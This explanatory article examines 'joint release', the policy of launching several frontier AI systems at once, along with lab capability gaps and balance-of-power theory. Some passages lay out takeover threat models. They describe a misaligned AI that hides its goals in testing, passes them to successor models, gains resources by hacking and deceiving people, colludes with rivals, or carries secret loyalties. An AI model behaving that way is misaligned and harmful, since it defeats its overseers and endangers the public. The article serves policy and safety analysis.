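# Releasing several frontier AI systems at the same time as a safety policy

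## What releasing several frontier systems together means

Joint release is a proposed policy under which several developers would deploy independently built frontier AI systems at about the same time, so that no single company, state or AI system has the most advanced capabilities to itself. A frontier system is an AI model, together with the tools it runs on, whose capability is at or near the highest anyone has reached. As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build most of these systems, and a group of Chinese and American companies is some months behind.

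Two worries motivate the policy. The first is that people who control an AI much stronger than any other could use it to dominate markets, elections or other states. The second is that the AI itself could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train these systems instead of writing them line by line. Nobody could stop a misaligned system that was far stronger than everything around it, so supporters of the policy hope that rival systems of similar strength would be able to stop it.

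A world is unipolar when one actor or system holds most of the power and multipolar when several hold comparable power. A lead is the time or capability by which one developer is ahead of the next. Two systems are at parity when they are close enough in capability that neither can overpower the other. Two systems with equal test scores may still not be at parity, because one may run on fifty times as many chips.

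### Three forms of the policy

Suppose four labs, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, are each building a system above some agreed level of capability. Ash finishes building and safety-testing its system on 1 March, Birch on 1 April, Cedar on 1 June and Dogwood on 1 December. If each lab releases its system when ready, Ash has the market to itself for a month and shares it with only Birch for the next two.

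Under a common-date rule, all qualifying developers release on one agreed date. Suppose the labs agree on 1 June a year in advance. Ash finishes three months early and Birch two, so both wait. Cedar finishes just in time, and if its testers find a fault in the last week of May, it must either miss the date or release a faulty system. Dogwood misses the date and releases in December, when three comparable systems are already out. Everyone can plan around a fixed date, but the labs have to choose it before they know when their systems will be ready.

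Under a minimum-number rule, no lab may release a system above the set capability until a required number of independent systems are ready, rather than until a scheduled date. If the number is three, the four labs' release date is again 1 June, but now it depends on when Cedar is ready. If Cedar slips to September, so do Ash and Birch, so the third-placed lab can delay the two ahead of it. If the number is two, release moves up to 1 April. The rule also requires somebody to decide which systems are independent. If Cedar trained its system on the outputs of Ash's, for example, the two may share faults, and it is unclear whether they should count as two systems.

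In cross-checking deployment, the systems check one another's work. Ash's system might write control software for an electricity grid. Birch's and Cedar's systems would examine the software before the grid operator installs it, and an engineer would settle any disagreement. Either of the other rules can set the timing of the release. This form is more demanding for the labs, because each must let competitors' systems inspect its own system's work, and the inspecting systems must be good enough to find problems.

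### Release and internal deployment

None of the three forms, as described, restricts Ash's internal deployment between March and June. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. For three months, Ash could have its system write code, run experiments and help design a successor. On 1 June, the three labs would appear to the public to be at the same level, while Ash had a better system internally. A rule that covers only public release equalizes the systems customers can buy, which may be quite different from the systems the labs have.

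A joint release rule also has to specify what counts as release, because models come out in stages. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. The next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, topped a widely used ranking while Google was still offering it only to selected users, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported. Companies keep some models internal for longer. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) noted in August that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back or were doing so then.

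### What joint release is not

Competition already puts several strong systems on the market, sometimes on the same day. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other, according to Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026) in *Fortune*. The Chinese business outlet Caijing identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Caijing's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战"* (2026) reported price cuts of about 40% and 50% from the previous generation and attributed them to pressure from Chinese models that customers can run on their own machines. On 5 February 2026, the same two companies had launched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex within minutes of each other, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026).

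These releases were either coincidences between competitors or attempts to spoil a rival's launch. Neither company had committed to wait for the other, then or in the future. OpenAI had already released its strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September, so only cheaper models from the same family came out on the same day as Opus 5.5. In a joint release, by contrast, a lab that is ready first has committed to wait for the others.

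Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. People in the industry argued about it through the second half of 2026, most loudly in the calls for it that September. Reporters covering the 22 September launches, including Nolan in a headline, took them as a sign that no slowdown was happening, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models*, remarked that the labs were supposed to be slowing down. Pacing is separate from joint release, because labs could release together every month at full speed, or all slow down by half and leave the leader exactly as far in front as before. Siegler compared the mood of August 2026 to a caution flag in motor racing, under which every car slows and nobody may overtake. That is a fair picture of pacing, which can preserve the running order, whereas joint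 release is meant to remove the period when only the front-runner has released its system. The two policies overlap when a rule requires a minimum number of labs to release together, since this delays the first lab's launch, though it need not delay that lab's research.

A joint release also differs from open publication of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights after publication. Developers in a joint release can keep their weights private and sell access through their own services, where they can watch for misuse and withdraw a faulty model. Publishing one model's weights can give many people access to AI, but it doesn't produce independent systems, because every copy starts with the same flaws.

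### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the terms of the debate. In a 2006 essay he defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a world government, a dictatorship or an AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether the first project to build a machine far beyond human ability would gain a large enough advantage to dominate the world, and described multipolar outcomes as the alternative. He saw dangers in these too. Competition among cheap digital workers could push human wages below subsistence, and a multipolar world might still become a singleton later.

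OpenAI's founders were more hopeful. When Sam Altman and Elon Musk announced the organisation in December 2015, they told the journalist Steven Levy that spreading AI widely was the best protection against its misuse. Altman argued that many AIs would restrain a bad one, just as the decent majority of people contain the few who are not, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than all others if it went wrong. This is still the core of the case for joint release. The analogy assumes that most of the AIs are good and that they fail independently. OpenAI took a different view of competition in its 2018 charter, in which it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that came close to building advanced AI first.

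In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a technical version of the idea of many AIs. His "comprehensive AI services" would be a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some of those tasks would involve building new services, so the collection could do what a single general superintelligence could. Drexler later argued that people could also use several very capable systems to check one another, under conditions that make collusion hard.

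Duettmann brings these ideas together in *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technology. Duettmann treats unipolar and multipolar as the ends of a range and lists the dangers at each. A multipolar world gives more people the means to carry out biological and cyber attacks, and its members may keep trying to seize control or get stuck in outcomes that none of them wants. A unipolar world can lock in the values of whoever runs it. It also has a single point of failure, has fewer people looking for faults in its AI, and may tempt frightened rivals to strike before it is complete. Duettmann argues that the multipolar side has been studied too little, but does not try to show that it is safer overall.

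A more recent argument for releasing several systems of roughly equal strength is that people can learn from the first failure and build the next system better. With one dominant AI, developers must get alignment right the first time, because nothing would remain that could correct a mistake. The usual reply is that competition erodes good behaviour, because systems that spend effort on human welfare lose ground to systems that spend everything on growth, even if all of them start out well aligned.

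These arguments are about what sort of world to aim for. Most writing on multipolar AI doesn't go from saying that several AIs are safer than one to saying that nobody should release until three are ready. Duettmann's essay favours a varied network of people, specialised tools and shared protocols. A joint release in 2026 would produce a narrower kind of multipolarity, with three or four very similar products from very large companies.

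### How close the developers are

The policy makes most sense if the leading companies are already close, since the first to finish then gives up little by waiting. In October 2026 they were close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Mantell and Stewart gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra 169 points each, GPT-6.1 Sol 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 166 each, which put three companies within three points of each other. Epoch AI had found earlier in the year that the best models with published weights trailed the frontier by 8 points on average, or about four months. At that rate, three points is about six weeks. The gap then widened, and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, a record for the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

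The ranking of the top models also changes quickly. On 27 October the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first on its index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon passed both the next day with 59. By 17 November Claude Fable 5.2 led and GPT-6.2 Astra was second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), so first place had gone from Anthropic to Google and back in three weeks. A day later Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, took third with 61. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists it as Google's fourth release in seven weeks.

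Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched the open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months more than Kimi. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

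Skill at cyberattack and defence matters more than most abilities if one system is to overpower another, and estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are somewhat longer for this skill. In October, Barry compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI and found a lag of 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

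However, how close the labs appear to be depends on which index is used. In October, Argon was three points behind the leader on Epoch's index, but on the Artificial Analysis index it scored 50 to the leader's 58, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Artificial Analysis moved that month to a new version of its index, 60% of which is based on private questions or answers, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. Under a minimum-number rule, the choice of test could therefore decide whether two labs qualify or four. These figures also cover only models that outsiders could test, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

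Whether 93 days is a small gap also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If capability doubles every *T* days and a follower reaches each level *L* days after the leader, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L/T*. If capability doubles every 93 days, the leader is twice as capable as its rival, which might still be able to resist it. If AI systems come to improve themselves so fast that capability doubles every week, the same gap is a factor of about ten thousand. This calculation is crude, since nobody has a unit of capability that doubles cleanly. But it shows why people who expect rapid self-improvement are not reassured by close scores, while people who expect steady progress think parity is nearly here already.

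### What the policy needs

No developer or government appears to have adopted joint release in any of its three forms. The most similar proposals in 2026 are for deciding whether a model may be released. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test them. An official who vets models one at a time could clear Ash in March and Dogwood in December, with no reason to delay either for the other.

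The case for joint release therefore rests on argument and on evidence from neighbouring questions. It depends on a chain of conditions, and the common-date rule can do without some that cross-checking cannot:

- The lead that matters must be one that a release date can remove. If the dangerous advantage comes from internal deployment, or from owning more chips, a shared launch leaves it in place.
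- Once the systems are out, they, or the people who run them, must actually hold one another in check. Several strong systems might just as well ignore each other's misconduct.
- Their failures must not coincide. Labs that use similar data and methods, and hire from the same pool of researchers, risk a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault strikes several systems at once.
- The systems must not collude, that is, cooperate against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. They could do so without exchanging a message if each can predict what the others will do.
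- The rule must not speed up the race. A lab in Cedar's position has a deadline to meet, and Ash has three spare months to spend on its next model.
- Competitors must be able to reach an agreement and keep it when breaking it would pay, across borders if Chinese developers are to count.
- Competition law must allow it. Rivals who jointly decide when to sell their products are doing something that antitrust authorities exist to prevent, so the labs may need an exemption.
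- Someone must have the authority to set the capability threshold, judge which systems are independent, find out what the labs run internally, and penalise a developer that goes early.

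## How a lone lead concentrates power, and what a joint release removes

A company three months ahead of its competitors normally just has a better product for three months. A lead in AI could matter more, because a frontier system can do research, including research on better AI, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Some people worry that the AI might take power for itself, others that a few people might use it to take over a state or that its owner might come to dominate the economy. A joint release would reduce all of these risks to some degree, but much of the danger arises inside the company before it has anything to release.

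### A misaligned system with no rival

Suppose Ash's system is misaligned and hides this by behaving well in testing. Ash uses it to develop the next model. Research speeds up, Birch and Cedar fall further behind, and because the system writes much of the training code, it can pass its goals to the next model. It still needs things Ash does not give it, such as computers outside Ash's control, money, and people to do physical work. It could get them by breaking into networks and by paying or deceiving people. If it is far better at this than anyone else at stopping it, it may gain an advantage large enough to overcome all opposition combined, usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

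A joint release changes the later steps. If Birch's and Cedar's systems are already guarding banks, power grids and data centres, Ash's system has to get past defenders about as capable as itself. Governments that see odd behaviour can also consult an AI other than Ash's. All this assumes that the rival systems would resist, which is a separate question. The release date doesn't affect the early steps, because they take place on Ash's computers. A misaligned system that expected strong rivals in June would also have a reason to act in May.

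### A small group seizing a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how people could use AI to take over a country in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They note that a coup has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers must be willing to fire and officials to carry out orders, and a plot can fail when enough of them refuse. Once AI systems can do this work, a plotter needs far fewer people to cooperate.

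The report identifies three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. Someone at a developer could train a system to be secretly loyal to them and to build the same loyalty into its successors, including any that the armed forces buy. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattack and weapons design. That AI could do the work of a huge staff of expert conspirators, without the risk that one of them would reveal the plot to a journalist.

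A joint release reduces exclusive access, at least to the systems on sale. It does nothing about open obedience, because if all four vendors' systems follow a president's orders, an army bought from four vendors is as obedient as one bought from a single vendor. Its effect on secret loyalties is harder to judge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that rival developers have the expertise and the incentive to expose a competitor's malpractice. But rivals who could only use the product as customers would find it very hard to detect a loyalty that stays dormant until one particular person gives a signal. Their checks would help more if they could examine Ash's system in depth, but Ash has good reason to refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

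### Market dominance

The commercial route to concentrated power is slower and needs no conspiracy. The company with the best system attracts the most customers and spends their payments on more chips to train its next system. Customers who have rebuilt their business around one company's AI find it expensive to leave.

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes where this could lead in a scenario called "Big AI". After a series of deepfake crises, the United States moves to restrict open models, investors demand closed ones, and a few firms come to own the AI that people use for most everyday things. In one of the scenario's two endings, "silicon blackmail", these firms control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them.

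A joint release would have some value because it would stop Ash from signing up the hospitals and banks before Cedar had anything to sell them. However, CFG's scenario already includes several dominant firms, so it could begin with a joint release by three large companies. CFG expects power to concentrate among chip suppliers and data-centre owners as well as model developers. If Ash owns five times as many data centres as Cedar, it can serve more customers at a lower price from the day after the launch.

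The number of developers also depends on how many the market will support. Forethought argues that rising training costs push towards fewer developers, though not necessarily only one. If a frontier system costs $50 billion to train and customers will pay $120 billion in total, two equal competitors each take in $60 billion and make a profit. If customers will pay only $80 billion, each takes in $40 billion and loses $10 billion, and one eventually gives up. A joint release rule can't keep that developer in business, and a rule requiring a minimum number of developers to release together would leave the survivor with nobody to release alongside.

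### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent case of a lone lead is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. Through a programme named Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software first. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Participants included Amazon's cloud business AWS, Cloudflare, Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks.

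Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in breaking into a target system, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

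How long the lead lasted depends on which version of Mythos Preview is compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the early version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By that measure the lead lasted a few weeks at most. But Anthropic had meanwhile given AISI a newer version, which finished it in 6 of 10. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), people who thought the two companies were level had been looking at the early version, while Glasswing participants had the stronger one. Epoch AI put the stronger version about 7 months ahead of the previous trend in cyber skills (with a 90% confidence interval of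 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead.

OpenAI caught up in the summer. In late June it previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group at the US government's request (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*). According to the technology news site The Decoder, Sol did better on The Last Ones than Claude Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, in results AISI published in July. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this test therefore lasted about twelve weeks. Other developers took longer. The best open-weight model AISI tested for its July comparison, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models from before the April jump. Aspen Digital reported that China's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the newest frontier models in a joint British and American test.

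A rule requiring two independent systems would have made little difference to any of this if it covered only public release, because Anthropic was not releasing the model to the public. A stricter rule that counted restricted previews as releases would have delayed Project Glasswing until OpenAI was ready. That delay would probably have slowed the discovery of software flaws. Epoch AI tracked 21 organisations and found that their reports of serious software flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may reflect the money participants spent on searching, since earlier models could already find many flaws. The maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

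Nobody seized power with Mythos Preview, but for those weeks the main protection against Anthropic misusing it was the company's own decision to use it for defence. In July, after OpenAI had caught up, Epoch AI noted that the two companies still decided who could use capabilities at this level.

OpenAI may already hold the next lone lead. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI has not yet reported how other companies' models perform on this network, so it is unclear whether any of them can do the same.

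### The internal-deployment objection

Mythos Preview was publicly announced, but other frontier models had not been. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that in November more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at the two companies that were far more powerful than anything on sale. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some people inside and outside the companies were discussing whether to reserve frontier models for internal use, and others were discussing whether to stop training new ones.

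If the companies did keep their best models internal, a joint release rule would have nothing to regulate. Unreleased models can also cause harm. Mills lists the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, among the incidents they caused. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

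In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned that a company that automates its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else without outsiders noticing. They argued that oversight concentrates on when products reach the public.

A standard month is the progress a lab makes in one month without the new system's help. On 1 March Ash finishes its system, and Cedar is three standard months behind. Ash's researchers now use the system and work four times as fast, so by 1 June they have made 3 × 4 = 12 standard months of further progress. Cedar has continued at the old pace and has just reached the level Ash reached in March. The two labs launch equal products together, but Ash's internal work is 12 standard months ahead. From June, Cedar also works four times as fast, so the gap stays the same size. Ash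 is still three calendar months ahead, as it was in March, but three months now contain four times as much progress.

The common date has not reduced this lead and may have increased it. If Ash had started selling its system on 1 March, Cedar's researchers could have bought access and also worked four times as fast. They would have reached Ash's March level in about three weeks, and Ash's lead would have stayed at three standard months instead of growing to twelve. This is the extreme case, because Ash would probably restrict competitors' use of its system and keep the best version for itself. Still, making the leader wait can prolong the exclusive access that the policy is meant to end.

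The fourfold pace is an assumption, and the size of Ash's lead depends heavily on it. AI that writes code quickly doesn't produce more chips to run experiments on, so research might speed up much less. At one and a half times the old pace, Ash would be 4.5 standard months ahead on 1 June, which would be inconvenient for Cedar but probably not dangerous to anyone else. Labs also get help from each generation of models, so Cedar would not really be working unaided in the spring. But if each better model speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing after the launch.

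A rule could try to cover internal deployment by forbidding Ash to use the system for AI research until Birch and Cedar have comparable ones. That would slow Ash's research, so the rule would involve pacing as well as joint release, and someone would have to check what Ash was doing on its own computers. Forethought suggests other ways to stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, such as outside oversight of how it trains and uses its AI. Governments could also require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. These sharing rules would require Ash to help its rivals early, while a joint release rule would require it to hold its product back.

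### One project or several

Some people would end the race between companies by merging them. Forethought's essay is about whether Western countries should have only one project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A joint release requires several projects, so the case for merging them is also a case against a joint release.

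A single project would have no Western competitor to race, and would probably be harder to steal from. Under a minimum-number rule, Ash and Birch would each have a finished system in storage for months, and a foreign intelligence service would need to break into only one of them. Forethought partly accepts both advantages but doubts they are large, because regulation could restrain the companies' race, and a single project might provoke China into speeding up and trying harder to steal the weights.

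Merging frontier AI projects into one would deliberately create a lone lead. The merged project would have no competitor with the skill to catch it misbehaving and little commercial reason to sell its best systems. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but the project could later abandon them, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Forethought's best guess, loosely held, is that merging would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power. Its authors put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many in the field do. Someone who put it at 50% could accept the whole argument about power and still prefer one careful project.

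Some critics of the essay think a merger would slow AI development a great deal, if only through bureaucracy, and count that as an advantage. Others compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some of the balls are disasters, so that more projects mean more draws. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned system, independently of the others. With three projects, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one is enough for catastrophe, three projects are nearly three times as dangerous as one. If two aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, catastrophe requires at least two failures out of three, which has a 2.8% chance. Whether three projects are much more or much less dangerous than one therefore depends on whether the aligned systems can stop the misaligned one. Racing could also raise each project's risk above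 10%, and shared faults would mean that the failures were not independent.

Another objection is that several companies under one government do not disperse political power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, so one president and one Congress can regulate them, buy from them, and in an emergency perhaps take control of them. The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol is a small example. OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic, but the public still did not get the model because the government had asked OpenAI to limit access. Forethought answers that a government has limited attention, so the more projects there are, the less closely it can bind itself to each. That seems a fair answer if the person trying to seize power is a company's chief executive, whom rival companies and the state could both resist, but it is much weaker if that person is the president.

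Dispersing power among states would require developers in more than one state, or a project that several states own. Forethought has since explored shared ownership in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as work in progress. In a podcast about the series, Forethought's Rose Hadshar discussed whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government. She also discussed a coalition modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran communications satellites as shared commercial infrastructure. A joint release could disperse power among states more directly by counting a Chinese system towards the minimum number of systems. Given the lag in early December 2026, the American labs would have had to wait about three months for one, the same length of time that Ash waits for Cedar.

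## Whether rival AI systems would hold one another in check

Having several AI projects is safer than having one only if the well-behaved systems can stop a misbehaving one. The idea that rivals of similar strength restrain each other is much older than AI. International relations scholars call it the balance of power and have argued for decades about when it works.

### Why states balance

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which argues that a balance of power can emerge even if no state wants one. States live under anarchy, meaning no authority above them can protect them, and Waltz assumed only that they want to survive. If one state grows much stronger than the rest, the others have reason to fear it, because nobody could make it keep a promise to leave them alone. They respond by building up their own strength or by forming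 alliances. Weaker states tend to join the weaker side, since the stronger side could conquer them.

James Madison had made a similar argument about the offices of a single government. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). An official who benefits from the powers of an office will defend them against other officials, so a constitution can use self-interested people to check one another. But Madison thought the main control on a government was its dependence on the people, and he regarded these arrangements as a backup.

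Both arguments assume actors with interests of their own to protect. An AI that does what its customers ask has none. Birch's system would defend a bank that had hired it against Ash's system, but not a hospital that had hired nobody. A balance among obedient systems is therefore a balance among the companies and states that give them orders. Waltz's theory fits much better if the systems are misaligned and seek power for themselves. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a dissertation that favours many AIs over one, suggests that training could produce such systems by repeatedly reinforcing a goal of not being switched off. They would have a motive to resist each other, but also to resist the people trying to control them.

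### Two powers or many

A minimum-number rule has to set a number, and theorists disagree about whether the world is more stable with two great powers or several. *International Subsystems* describes both positions, citing Morton Kaplan in favor of several powers and Waltz in favor of two.

Waltz argued in a 1964 essay on the Cold War that when there are only two great powers, each knows whom to watch. Neither can rely on others to counter its rival, so each responds quickly when the other gains. Waltz (2000) added that uncertainty grows with the number of powers, because each must estimate the strength of more rivals and guess which alliances will hold.

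Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued the opposite, also in 1964, claiming that a two-power system is more fragile than one with many powers. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship and five have ten. More relationships mean more chances for two countries to be opponents on one question and partners on another, which makes it harder for a permanent hostile bloc to form. Each power must also divide its attention among its rivals. With five powers, each rival gets about a quarter of it, which may be too little to sustain an arms race. Deutsch and Singer conceded that even a system of many powers tends to destroy itself in the long run.

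In 1990, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder described two further problems that arise when there are several powers. In buck-passing, each threatened state waits for another to resist the aggressor. Britain, France and the Soviet Union did this in the 1930s, when many leaders believed that defenders had the advantage and that there was time to wait. In chain-ganging, states commit themselves so firmly to their allies that one ally's quarrel draws in the rest. This happened in 1914, when leaders believed that whoever attacked first would win.

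Rival AI systems could leave an attack unanswered or start a conflict by mistake. If one company's system attacks another company's customers, two other companies may each prefer that the other use its computing power to help. If the companies connect their defences so that an attack on one automatically triggers a response from all, a false alarm at one company could start an unintended conflict. With only two systems, it would be clear which one has to respond, but if either failed, nothing would be left to check the other.

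### The historical test

Waltz held that dominance by one power had led other states to balance against it "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Nine scholars tested the theory elsewhere and published the results in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007).

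The researchers made eight case studies, covering Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, China before its unification, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They counted an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might come to dominate the whole system, so an alliance against a local rival did not count. They counted a system as mainly hierarchical once one state had political and military control over most of it. They also looked for failed attempts at balancing, because the theory could be right about how states behave even if it was wrong about the result.

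One state usually came to dominate the others. Kaufman and colleagues describe this as happening "over and over again", and conclude that evidence from outside Europe contradicts much of the conventional wisdom about the balance of power.

Their book discusses several reasons why balancing can fail. Stopping a conqueror benefits every threatened state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. The conqueror can exploit this by offering some of them a share of the gains. States are also often unsure which neighbour is the main threat, and by resisting the old dominant power they may help a new one take its place. In China, for example, Qin conquered its six rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BCE, and the last of them, Qi, had stood aside while the other five fell.

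Eight cases cannot give a probability for AI, and ancient kingdoms differ from software in almost every way. But the tendency of rivals to balance one another may be peculiar to modern Europe, so it is not a safe basis for expecting rival AIs to do the same. Even in Europe, according to one explanation that Kaufman and colleagues cite, the balance lasted partly because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining from the edges of the system and opposing whoever was strongest at its centre. If the same holds for AI, a release rule that kept newcomers out would remove one of the things that help a balance last.

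### What balancing would need from AI systems

The theory and its failures suggest five conditions for rival systems to hold one another in check. The rivals must be nearly equal, be able to see a threat, have time to respond, and have defences that can hold. They must also have separate interests, or they may join the aggressor instead of resisting it.

Rival systems appear nearly equal on public tests, but the companies' unreleased models and stocks of chips may be much less equal. Wu argues that rivals don't need to be exactly equal, because each needs only enough strength to resist the others, and that usually takes less time to gain than the strength to dominate. Wu gives the example of the United States, which did not gain control of the world even while it alone had the atomic bomb. But American leaders never seriously tried to use their monopoly to gain that control, and a misaligned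 AI might try.

Threats are harder to detect in software than in armies. Generals can count an enemy's tanks in satellite images, but a misaligned system that hides its goals looks like a well-behaved one until it acts. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly as developers add data and computing power. Birch's system might notice strange traffic from Ash's data centres if it had access to the network, but it could not detect an experiment that Ash was running in secret.

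Wu notes that scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and that the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Those nearly seven years gave rivals a chance to catch up or find a countermeasure, whereas a new method of breaking into computers can be in use the day after its discovery. Some parts of a takeover, such as building factories or weapons, would still take months. The defending systems would be as fast as the attacker, but the people who have to authorise a response would be slower.

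### Lag, attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put lead, time and defence into one model, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether advanced AI will leave one dominant system or several. They consider AIs that seek power and would attack a rival to keep it from interfering. In the simplest version there are two, and the second begins its development some time after the first. The attack succeeds if it comes before the second AI has finished its defence:

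attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose Ash's system needs 10 days to prepare an attack, Cedar's needs 4 days to prepare a defence, and Cedar's system starts 92 days after Ash's. The defence is ready on day 96, long after the attack on day 10. If both systems start on 1 June, the defence is ready on day 4 and the attack on day 10 fails. This is the best formal argument for joint release, because it shows how changing a release date can leave two surviving AIs instead of one dominant one.

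A shared release date does not always prevent the attack from succeeding. If a defence takes 12 days to prepare, the 10-day attack succeeds even with no lag. An AI also counts as released in this model once it is pursuing its goals autonomously, whether or not anyone intended that. If Ash's system gets out of control during internal deployment in March, the lag is again 92 days, despite the labs' agreement to release in June.

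Nobody knows how long the lag, an attack or a defence would actually last, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack 6 and a defence 3, one AI is almost certain to win. If the lag averages 15, an attack 30 and a defence 3, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. They are provisionally pessimistic because they think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack and that the lag is longer than the attack.

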